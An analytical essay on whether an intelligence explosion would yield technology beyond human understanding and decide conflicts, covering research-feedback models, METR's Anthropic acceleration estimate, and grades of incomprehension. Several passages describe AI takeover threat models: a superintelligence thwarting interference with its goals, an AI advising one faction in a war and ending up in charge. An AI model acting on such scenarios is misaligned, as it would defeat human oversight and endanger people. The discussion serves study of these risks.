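# Would an intelligence explosion produce technology beyond human understanding, and would it decide a conflict?

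## What is claimed, and by whom?

An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research, so that years of advances take months or less. The idea goes back to 1959, and writers have since attached two predictions to it. The first is that the resulting technology will be so advanced that people can no longer understand it. The second is that whoever holds that technology will overwhelm any opponent whose forces rely on technology people do understand. The second prediction does not follow from the first without further steps, though readers can easily think it does because authors often make the two together. Some of the most confident believers in the second prediction do not rely on the first at all.

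Three other terms recur in this literature. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) defines the term strictly. It excludes the chess computer Deep Blue, which is good at only one thing, and also companies and the scientific community, which do many things worse than a single person does. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. A technology explosion is very rapid progress across science and engineering, driven by AI systems that do research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, uses a century of progress in a decade as a rough yardstick. It treats separately an "industrial explosion", in which robots and factories build more robots and factories.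 An intelligence explosion does not guarantee a technology explosion or an industrial one, because AI could become much better at AI research while slow experiments and slow construction delayed everything else.

The last term is decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom introduced in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 summary of the relevant chapter, defines it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. This is much more than winning a war. An AI system that wrecked civilisation and perished with it would never have had a decisive strategic advantage, so an AI can be dangerous without one. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger Govind Pimpale proposes a more workable test with two conditions: one actor can stop all others from developing stronger technology than its own while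 continuing its own development, and it would plausibly have the political will to do so. The late 1940s show why political will matters. Only the United States then had practical atomic weapons, and several American hawks wanted a preventive war against the Soviet Union, but the idea never got further than a strategy exercise.

### From Good to Aschenbrenner

The mechanism comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once a machine is good enough, people can set it to designing a better one, and an "explosion" will follow in which machines take over all the problems of science and technology. He thought the result would be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. Good (1965) gave the better-known version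 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He expected such a machine to leave human intelligence far behind and to be the last invention people need make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Good was more careful than later writers about what people could understand. He thought his own theory of the brain would partly explain how the first ultraintelligent machine behaved, but he gave up on explaining the later machines, which other machines would design, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He did not discuss war between states in these passages, and any conflict he had in mind was between people and the machine.

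Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that the arrival of superhuman intelligence is a point "where our models must be discarded", and that science-fiction writers trying to extrapolate towards it already felt "an opaque wall across the future". Vinge also distinguished a "weakly superhuman" mind, which is a human-like mind running very fast, from a "strongly superhuman" one, which differs in kind. To illustrate the difference, Vinge asked whether a thousand years of thinking by a dog's brain, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. The distinction matters because a person could in principle follow a design from the fast mind, given enough time, whereas a design from the other kind of mind might stay out of reach however long anyone studied it. The analogy gives no reason, however, to think that people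 stand to superintelligence as dogs stand to people.

Vinge argued that Good's machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also argued that the competitive advantage of each advance in automation, "economic, military, even artistic", is so compelling that a country which bans it merely ensures that someone else gets it first. This second point explains why states would race, but it does not imply that the winner could conquer the loser.

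In the 2003 paper, Bostrom expected the first superintelligence to quickly develop any technology people could already foresee, along with others "of which we are as yet clueless". He listed weaponry "probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power" among the foreseeable technologies, as an application of molecular manufacturing (building things atom by atom), beside space probes and the elimination of ageing. The paper's strongest military claim therefore rests on technology that people could already describe in 2003. The 2014 book then turned to how large a lead one project might get, with an argument that does not depend on whether people could understand the technology. In Grace's summary, a faster takeoff makes for a wider gap between projects. Leading projects in the past have been a few months to a few years ahead of the next, and if progress is accelerating steeply, a project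 that starts just behind may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to competition between great powers. He starts from the premise that hundreds of millions of AGIs could automate AI research, according to the abstracts that Stanford Digital Economy Lab published for a 2024 event on his essay series *Situational Awareness*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI roughly able to do the intellectual work people do.) The military chapter of the series, *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), then describes billions of automated scientists and engineers doing decades' worth of weapons development. He argues that a lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991, and that a few months might be enough in a very rapid intelligence explosion.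 He thinks it likely that the leader could destroy a rival's nuclear forces pre-emptively.

He also makes claims about comprehension, predicting in the same chapter "completely new paradigms we can't yet begin to imagine". Elsewhere in the series, according to AI Law Wiki's summary of *Situational Awareness*, he cites the Go champion Lee Sedol, who lost a match to a machine in 2016, and writes that superintelligence "will be like this across many domains". The vocabulary has since appeared in military writing. *The Singleton Paradox*, from the US Marine Corps University, uses "singleton", Bostrom's word for a single supreme decision-making agency, for an AI that would run the defence of whichever nation or group built it.

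### The argument in four premises

None of these writers set the whole argument out step by step. Put together from what they wrote, it has four premises:

1. Speed. AI systems come to do most AI research and then most other research, and both become very fast.
2. Opacity. Some of the technology that results passes beyond human understanding.
3. Superiority. Technology of that sort beats forces built on technology that people understand.
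4. Lead. One side alone holds it for long enough to use it.

If all four premises hold, the side with the lead can win. But any one of them can fail on its own, and opacity is the most interesting one to remove.

Aschenbrenner's argument doesn't depend on technology beyond human understanding. He writes, "No godlike advances are necessary for a decisive military advantage", and says the difference in technology in the Gulf War was not "godlike or unfathomable" either. In his case against nuclear deterrence, better sensors find the submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones sabotage the missiles, and robot factories turn out thousands of interceptors for each missile that survives. Whether any of this would work is a hard question, but the ideas are easy to understand. Though he also describes unimaginable paradigms, his argument requires only the weaker premise that a large enough lead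 in ordinary, intelligible technology is decisive.

Pimpale gives two reasons to expect that the first decisive weapon, if there is one, will be something humans can understand. AI systems will probably reach the easier technologies first, most of which people already expect within 20 to 50 years. And an actor that finds one workable route to dominance has a strong incentive to take it at once, because waiting for something more exotic gives rivals time to catch up. Pimpale's example of an anticipated weapon is the atomic bomb, which H. G. Wells described in a 1914 novel based on what physicists then knew about radium. Seven of the eight routes to dominance on Pimpale's list are specific, such as drone swarms, cyberweapons and biological weapons, and the eighth is "unknown unknowns".

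I would put little weight on the Wells example, which is one good guess picked out in hindsight, and the first of the two reasons assumes that what is hard for people is also hard for AI. The argument also depends on how fast the takeoff is. In one lasting hours or weeks, as Pimpale acknowledges, the first project might reach technologies that were otherwise decades or centuries away, and would have less reason to stop at familiar ones. Still, the argument seems broadly right that technology beyond human understanding is more likely to appear late in an intelligence explosion than early, and that a war might come early.

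Technology could also be beyond human understanding without deciding a conflict. AI systems might produce a theorem or a drug that nobody understands and that has no military use, or both sides might have the same weapon that neither understands. In a different case, people could understand each advance, but progress would be too fast for them to take it all in. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this case with a thought experiment in which the past century's technology arrives on schedule but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People in that world would make bad decisions about nuclear weapons even though they were capable of understanding the physics.

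Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disputed the lead premise in a dissent he contributed to Grace's page. He argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. When a commenter objected that the team need only outmatch the world's armies, Christiano replied that even a 1,000-fold jump would leave the team smaller than those armies. This arithmetic is a good answer to stories about a small laboratory conquering the planet, but a much weaker one to Aschenbrenner, whose leader is the United States and starts with a large share of the world's output. Christiano did accept that a very fast change in capability could bring a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise.

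### Four grades of understanding

What would it mean for a technology to be "beyond human understanding"? The phrase covers failures of four different abilities:

- Foreseeing: knowing, before anyone builds it, that a technology is possible and roughly what it would do.
- Explaining: seeing why a design works once someone shows it to you.
- Checking: establishing that it works, by trial or by proof, without knowing why.
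- Countering: having a countermeasure, that is, a device or tactic that reduces the effect of the weapon.

People can have any one of these and lack the others. In 1925 nobody was predicting public-key cryptography, the method that lets strangers exchange secrets over an open line, yet undergraduates now learn it in a week. A drug trial can show that a medicine works when no one knows how. Similarly, in formal verification, a computer can check a proof or program step by step against stated rules even if no one understands why it works. In the late 1940s the Soviet Union had spies' reports on the American bomb and a weapons programme of its own, but for some years it had no bomb to answer with. Conversely, an air force can bomb a missile factory without knowing how the missile steers.

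Good's refusal to guess at the machines' principles, Vinge's opaque wall and Aschenbrenner's unimagined paradigms are all failures of foresight, the mildest grade of incomprehension and one that people have lived with throughout the history of technology. Only the dog and perhaps the Go match concern the stronger claim that people would be unable to explain a design even with it in front of them. The usual example is a medieval engineer shown the plans of an air conditioner. In a battle, the ability to counter a weapon matters most directly. The other abilities affect the outcome mainly through it, since an opponent who neither foresaw a weapon nor can explain it will probably be slower to find a countermeasure. This delay, which is a matter of degree, is the most plausible link between the two halves of the claim.

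### Whose understanding, and which conflict

It also matters who fails to understand the technology. If only the opponent fails to, the owner gains surprise, though ordinary secrecy can produce the same effect without superintelligence. If the owner does not understand its own weapons, it takes on a risk, because it may not know when they will break down or whether they will obey. In its full form, the claim is that no human understands the technology, so the owner gets both the surprise and the risk. But a state that is behind may still have capable AI systems of its own, which might explain or counter a weapon that its generals do not understand.

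The conflict can be of two kinds. The first is between states with unequal AI. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) use the term "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will be able to neutralise its opponents easily. They attribute this view to Aschenbrenner. They also quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on turning a temporary lead into a durable advantage, and Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who compare a sole possessor of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But Pimpale reports that Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals who fear such an outcome to sabotage the leader's AI projects before it can happen.

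In the second kind of conflict, AI systems act against people. Bostrom's 2003 paper already described a superintelligence that could thwart any attempt to interfere with its goal, and Amadori and colleagues call the modern version of this view the extinction doctrine. Its adherents largely agree with the dominance camp about how fast AI will progress and how powerful it will become, but they don't share that camp's assumption that the people who build a superintelligence will be able to keep it working for them. Adherents of a third view, called the replacement doctrine, expect AI to take over much of the work people do but deny that it will give any one actor the means to prevail over all the others.

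The premises differ between the two kinds of conflict. In a conflict between states, the main premise is about how long a rival takes to catch up. When AI systems act against people, it is about whether the people have other AI systems that will reliably take their side. Opacity also plays a different role in this second kind, because people are both the opponent who cannot explain the weapon and the supposed owner who should have checked the system that designed it. A real conflict might involve both kinds. In a comment beneath Grace's summary, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that an AI takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with an AI advising one of them and somehow in charge afterward.

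## How much new technology could AI research produce, and how fast?

The speed premise contains two claims. The first is that AI systems will make AI research much faster. The second is that the resulting systems will then speed up the rest of science and engineering, including weapons development. Researchers have modeled the first claim mathematically and have recently begun to measure it inside one company. The second has much less evidence, although it matters more in a war, because people must test, build and learn to use equipment before an army can fight with it.

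### How AI research could feed on itself

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a feedback loop. As AI systems get better and faster at AI research and development (R&D), they add to the workforce that does it. That workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. The paper's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. It concentrates on software, meaning the algorithms, data and code that go into a model. A company can use an improved model to develop the next one almost immediately, whereas better chips usually require years of factory construction first.

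Earlier technologies also helped improve themselves. Engineers used computers to design better computers, for example, but people still did much of the work, so each improvement sped up only part of the process. This feedback gets stronger as AI systems take over more of the tasks. If they took over all of them, Chan and colleagues estimate, a single large developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers on the chips it already has. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and AI systems working on one set of research tasks produced about half a million tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers that leading companies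 employ now. The estimate assumes that a system as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than today's systems, which may be optimistic.

They do not think the loop has taken hold yet. They think the productivity gains from automation are still too small for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

### The returns to research effort

Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times AI efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Write A for efficiency and C for cumulative effort, and A is then proportional to C^r. If r is 2, twice the effort gives four times the efficiency. Once AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, a doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so new effort arrives in proportion to A:

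A = C^r and dC/dt = kA, which together give (1/A) dA/dt = rk · A^(1 − 1/r)

The left-hand side of the last equation is the growth rate of efficiency. When r is 1, the exponent is zero and efficiency grows by the same percentage every month. When r is below 1, the exponent is negative and growth slows, because the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than the workforce grows. When r is above 1, growth keeps getting faster.

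Small differences in r greatly change how far efficiency must rise before progress is ten times as fast as at the start. The last column of this table is calculated on the assumption that the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, the figure Chan and colleagues use for software progress today.

| r | Gain in efficiency needed for a tenfold pace | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1,000,000-fold | about 37 months |
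| 1.5 | 1,000-fold | about 20 months |
| 1.9 | about 130-fold | about 14 months |

Chan and colleagues use a more general formula in their supplement, where λ measures how much progress rises when more researchers work at the same time, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β), and r = λ/β. The simpler formula above is the special case in which λ equals 1. They set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. Each doubling of A then takes 76% as long as the one before. After eight or nine doublings, when A has grown roughly 370-fold, progress is ten times as fast as today, so a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. They estimate that this would happen about 17 months after full automation, if r stays at that level and nothing else slows progress.

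A λ of 1.40 is generous, because it means that doubling the number of researchers working in parallel more than doubles the rate of progress. The philosopher Toby Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the formula comes from a theory of economic growth in which λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have trouble coordinating. Keeping r at 1.39 but setting λ to 1 raises the necessary gain from about 370-fold to about 3,900-fold, and the time from 17 months to about 23. The time increases proportionally less than the gain because the first few doublings take up most of it.

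Software might also run out of room to improve. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that between 6 and 16 powers of ten of improvement will remain after AI systems have taken over AI research. The low end is a millionfold improvement, which is the amount needed for a tenfold pace if r is 1.2. One reason to expect a lot of room is that language models learn very inefficiently. On one measure in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs by adulthood.

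### How far to trust the estimates

The values of r come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), a post for the research group Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models, and compared its growth with estimates of how fast software in each field had improved. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. But the 90% ranges for computer vision and reinforcement learning both include values well below 1, where the loop fizzles out, and the range for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21. Their second method uses OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on computing power since late 2022, and the growth rates they give for it imply an r just under 1.

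Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that the data are poor. Papers on language models leave out ideas from other areas, such as a design trick in today's models that owes much to work on image recognition. Counting academic research properly might raise r, because university departments have probably grown more slowly than AI companies. Chan and colleagues point to a bias in the other direction. Software and computing power improved together, so the estimates may credit software with some progress that required bigger machines. If so, r would be lower with a fixed number of chips.

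The philosopher David Thorstad (2025) argues that diminishing returns will prevent any explosion, because good ideas become harder to find and each improvement takes more effort than the last. The estimates of r already account for this effect, which β measures. They are above 1 because efficiency in these fields has grown faster than the effort put into it, even though ideas were getting harder to find. Thorstad's conclusion would still follow if the true r were below 1, or soon fell below 1 as the easy gains ran out. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, when progress meets physical limits, and that nobody knows how far off those limits are.

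A shortage of chips for experiments is a harder objection to answer. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and a million extra researchers with no extra chips would have to share the same experiments. Ho and Whitfill work through the standard Cobb–Douglas case, in which more labour always helps but helps less when computing power stays fixed. They estimate that computing power accounts for about two thirds of the research input, so only a third of r counts towards the feedback loop. This lowers their central estimates of r from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.63, which is too low for an explosion.

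A less favourable formula puts an absolute limit on how much extra labour can speed up progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* illustrates the economists' argument with a case in which even unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. If labour and computing power have equal weight in that formula, speeding up progress tenfold takes about 800 times the labour. A 30-fold limit would rule out a runaway explosion but not a very large acceleration. Similarly, a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself could begin with a big jump, since the first fully automated workforce might be thousands of times larger than the human workforce it replaced.

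Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well AI labour can substitute for experiments, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Chan and colleagues conclude from this work that a software explosion is not possible if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. If small experiments can show what will work in large models, the obstacle is much smaller. The evidence is mixed. Researchers already predict the performance of large models from very small ones, but the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs and only small gains in little ones. Better experiments inside AI companies could probably settle whether small experiments are enough, and the answer matters more to the forecast than a small refinement to the estimate of r.

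Experiments also take time, and the formulas don't account for this well. Taken literally, they imply that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress instantly. Ord instead considers the time needed for one cycle of the feedback loop, which he calls the generation time. He proves that efficiency can grow without limit by some fixed date only if the generation time shrinks quickly towards zero, which he thinks is very unlikely. Some improvements, such as rewriting the program that surrounds a model, take seconds, but new ways of training take months, and a successor to the machines that print advanced chips could take decades. Ord finds it plausible that growth would climb from its human pace to a much faster machine pace, stay there for a while and then level off.

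The time needed to train each new model could make progress slower than the 17-month projection. The projection's ninth doubling takes only about two weeks, whereas a large training run today can take three months or more. A company could still keep to the schedule if each run delivered several doublings at once, or if it kept improving a finished model without training a new one. It is unclear how much progress either method could deliver.

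Ord also points out that the formulas model efficiency, not intelligence. When A rises, a company can run more AI researchers on the same chips, but the models have no good way to represent cleverer researchers. In Vinge's terms, the formulas describe something closer to a very fast human-like mind than to a different kind of mind. The estimates of r are therefore relevant to how much technology AI systems could produce, but hardly relevant to whether people could understand it.

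### What METR found at Anthropic

AI systems already do a good deal of the work in AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of Anthropic's R&D work that AI systems did largely on their own, with people supervising only in broad terms, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

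Neither figure measures the speed of research. One suggestion in the discussion of Thomas Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's code output is that faster coding lets a team try more ideas without finding good ones any more often. The steps that remain slow also limit the overall pace. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and the other half can't go any faster, even instant, perfect coding at most doubles the pace.

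The best measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. It concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, an acceleration factor of about two. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

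The estimate relies mainly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from scaling up computing power faster. It attributes most of the acceleration to AI, perhaps 80%, though it is unsure of that number. Anthropic's staff still run the research and use the models mainly as assistants, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon count for more.

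Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and so may exaggerate the improvement. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, Bot Mutiny reports, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model said they thought they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, and the gap between 12 and 2 suggests that much of an individual's gain may not increase the company's output.

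AI progress has also sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that scores on Epoch AI's own index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. A new method can therefore double the pace of progress without any feedback loop. The case that the latest doubling is different depends on METR's judgement about evidence that mostly remains secret.

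Still, the result is higher than some well-informed people expected. The forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also said that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold in July. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the work and has little confidence in that finding. An acceleration factor of two with people still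 in charge is good evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but it cannot test the forecast of ten, which depends on what happens after full automation.

### A century of progress in a decade

Faster AI research leads to a technology explosion only if the AI systems it produces also speed up other fields. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that they would, because AI research effort is growing much faster than human research effort. The number of human researchers grows by less than 5% a year. At the time of the paper, the computing power available to run AI systems was growing about 2.5-fold a year and the efficiency of running them about tenfold, so the AI workforce at a given level of skill could grow about 25-fold a year. While AI contributes little to research, this growth hardly affects total research effort. Once AI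 matches human researchers, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think likely within two decades and possible well within one, total effort would grow at close to the AI rate.

They then estimate how much research effort it would take to make a century's worth of progress in a decade. Their formula is similar to the one for AI research and accounts for ideas getting harder to find and researchers getting in each other's way. It gives at least 600 times as much effort by the end of the decade as at the start. They round this up to 1,000, then multiply by ten to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, which gives 10,000. Even their conservative scenario, in which training runs stop growing and there is no software feedback loop, yields about ten million times the effort. That is a thousand times what they estimate a century of progress in a decade would need, and they consider such progress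 more likely than not.

The weak point is the tenfold allowance for experiments and equipment, which is a guess. If thinking can partly replace laboratory work, a factor of ten may well be enough. But if each discovery in a field requires a fixed number of experiments, more thinking can't make up for missing ones, even with a thousandfold surplus of researchers.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average across fields, so rapid advances in mathematics, computer science and the parts of biology that rely on simulation could make up for a complete standstill in medicine or particle physics. They add that research labour would be so abundant that it would be worth devoting millions of years of it to choosing the best experiments and analysing every result. AI researchers could also reanalyse old data, simulate some of what laboratories now test, draw on many fields at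 once, and spend the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes on one problem.

These are good replies to the claim that technology in general would barely speed up, but the first does not apply to weapons. A century of progress could occur in fields that need no laboratory, such as mathematics, where AI systems have recently solved famous open problems. A weapon, however, is not ready until its slowest essential part is, and that part is usually physical. A missile with excellent guidance software, for example, can't be used until its engine has been developed. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulatory compliance all take time.

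Fields also differ in how quickly an AI system can find out whether it is right. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check an answer at once, and companies have used this to train models on enormous numbers of attempts. AI research has some of this advantage, because an AI system can change a model's code and measure the result. In biology, the answer may come from a slow, noisy and expensive experiment. Ord raises the possibility that AI performance will level off wherever results can't be scored automatically. Much of weapons engineering probably falls in between, because simulations are good for some problems, such as airflow over a wing, and poor for others, such as how a new material ages in salt air.

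### From a design to a weapon in service

A new weapon passes through several stages before anyone can rely on it in battle. Abundant AI labour would shorten all of them, but by very different amounts.

| Stage | What more thinking can shorten | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Calculations, software, comparing alternatives | Little, where the science is known |
| Experiment | Choosing experiments, simulating them, reading the results | Waiting for samples to react, grow or fail |
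| Materials | Finding substitutes, planning supply | Mining, refining, building new plants |
| Testing | Planning trials, predicting faults | Flights, firings and endurance trials |
| Manufacture | Laying out production lines, directing workers and robots | Building factories and making each unit |
| Training | Writing manuals, building simulators, automating the operator's job | Practice by crews and exercises by whole units |

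In an invented example, a weapon takes ten years to go from first idea to service. People spend four of those years thinking and six on experiments, construction and practice. If AI does the thinking a hundred times faster, the four years shrink to about two weeks, but the weapon still takes a little over six years, so the programme is only about 1.7 times faster. To finish in a year, the state would also have to cut the physical work to about a sixth of its original length.

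Better planning can achieve some of that. A good simulation can replace the first dozen prototypes, and a state with fifty test stands can run fifty engines at once. But if each new version has to correct the faults of the last, the tests must happen one after another, and more stands don't help. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine all of history running ten times faster, so that about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic bomb test. In reality the gap was about six and a half years, and a large part of the work was building the huge plants that produced uranium and plutonium, which would not have gone faster with ten times as many physicists.

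Some weapons skip most of these stages. A cyberweapon is made of code, so its makers can test it on copies of the target's software and reproduce it at almost no cost. A biological weapon requires laboratory work, but the organism then copies itself, whereas a vaccine against it has to be manufactured, distributed and injected into each person, as Chan and colleagues point out. Better software for finding targets or steering drones needs trials, but it can run on weapons already in service. If AI research speeds up sharply, its first military effects will therefore probably come through code and through equipment that already exists in large numbers, with new kinds of hardware coming later.

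MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an industrial explosion to follow, which would speed up the slowest stages. Machines have long automated parts of manufacturing, but people still have to do the rest, so adding more machines eventually stops raising output much. If AI and dextrous robots could replace nearly all skilled human labour, that limit would disappear. Robots could mine the materials, make the parts, assemble more robots, and build the factories and power stations for the next round. Industry could then keep doubling without needing more human workers.

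Robots would have to become much better and cheaper first. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. They expected better AI to solve much of the problem of controlling robots, and mass production to lower their price, as it did for solar panels. The price of solar panels per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while total capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. That took about half a century, and the growth in capacity required factories at every step. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a fairly gradual start because people would have to help build the first sophisticated robots, but they think AI systems would shorten this phase by designing the robots and managing the people who build them.

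If a technology explosion comes some years before an industrial explosion, a state will for a time have far more good designs than its factories can build. Aschenbrenner's scenario, in which robot factories produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile, would come after that period. A state that fought earlier would have to rely on software, small numbers of new weapons, and whatever its existing factories could make.

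There are also institutional limits. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in November 2026 that human and organisational change, more than AI capability, will set the pace of AI's effects. Armed forces are a good example, because budgets, procurement rules, safety boards and training cycles all slow their adoption of new technology. Training is probably the hardest to speed up, since officers have to learn what a new weapon can do and then reorganise their units around it. One reply is that governments can choose to relax some of these limits. Governments at war, or afraid of one, have often cut procedures that seemed impossible to cut in peacetime. AI systems could also take over some of the staff work and operate some weapons themselves, which would leave fewer people to train.

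Fear of a rival would weaken the institutional limits more than the physical ones. A minister can sign a contract overnight or waive a safety review, but neither makes a furnace heat up faster or shows how an untested missile will fly. A state that skips flight tests gets its missile sooner but doesn't learn whether it works until it is used in combat.

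## Could some technology be beyond human understanding?

The opacity premise is that a century of progress in a decade would produce some technology beyond human understanding. Such technology would be more than unfamiliar, since people can learn to understand unfamiliar things. The clearest version of the premise is what Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, calls strong cognitive uncontainability. An agent has this property if its strategies rest on facts we lack, so we would not expect them to work even if we were shown them.

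The standard example is cooling a house. Someone from the tenth century could understand the problem and might suggest building on a windy hill, or running water from a stream through the living room. They would not think of air conditioning, and even a full blueprint would not help them. An air conditioner pumps a fluid round a closed loop of pipe. A compressor squeezes the fluid while it is a gas, which makes it hot, and the hot gas gives up heat to the air outdoors and turns to liquid. The liquid then passes through a narrow valve into low-pressure pipe, where it boils and becomes cold enough to draw heat out of the room. A reader who didn't know that pressure affects temperature, or that electricity can drive a pump, might see from the blueprint that the machine moves a liquid around, but not why that would cool a room.

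Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, distinguishes being beyond human understanding from being unpredictable in the way a chess computer is. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue, so a weaker player can't predict them all. But the weaker player knows the rules of chess and can often see afterwards why a move worked. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) turns the point about prediction into a proof. A person who could predict every decision of a superintelligence could make the same decisions, and so would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. The proof only rules out predicting every action in advance. People might still predict the outcome, as Deep Blue's builders did when they expected it to play to win, or understand the actions later.

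How much an agent can surprise people also depends on the setting. Even a perfect player can only draw at noughts and crosses against a person who knows the basic strategy, because the game is small enough to work out completely. Arbital adds that this limit holds only while a machine is confined to the game's moves. If it could turn its circuits into a radio and pay a bystander to punch its opponent, it would have many more options. War offers far more options than any board game, so surprises are likely.

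### Not yet, not in time, or never

"Beyond human understanding" can mean three things:

- Not understood yet: people lack some facts, but someone could teach them.
- Not understood in time: people could learn the facts, but teaching them takes longer than the technology lasts.
- Never understandable: no amount of teaching or time would be enough.

Air conditioning belongs in the first group for people in the tenth century. A good teacher could probably have explained the main idea to them in an afternoon, because they already knew that wet skin feels cold as it dries, and people had cooled water in porous jars since antiquity. The teacher could have used a piston in a closed tube to show them that squeezing air heats it.

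Whether people can master a technology before it is replaced depends on the pace of progress. Suppose specialists need T years to master a technology that stays in use for L years at the ordinary pace. If progress accelerates by a factor of a, the technology stays in use for only L/a years, so specialists master it in time only if a is less than L/T. With invented figures of 20 years of use and five years of learning, the limit is a fourfold acceleration. At ten times the ordinary pace, the technology would be obsolete after two years, three years before specialists could master it.

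This simple calculation leaves out that AI tutors might shorten the training, and that one generation of a technology usually shares principles with the next, so learners would not have to start from nothing. But the volume of material would be another obstacle. At ordinary reading speed, about 60 million people would need a full working day to read the 10 trillion tokens that OpenAI's chips can generate daily. Most of that text would not be worth reading, but someone would have to find the parts that were.

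Technology that one side will understand, but "not in time", can still affect the outcome of a conflict. An army that needs ten years to understand its enemy's weapon is no better off in a battle today than an army that never will, and in a short war even "not yet" could be decisive. The third reading matters for claims about permanent limits, such as that a state left behind could never catch up, or that people could never learn to supervise AI systems however slowly those systems progressed.

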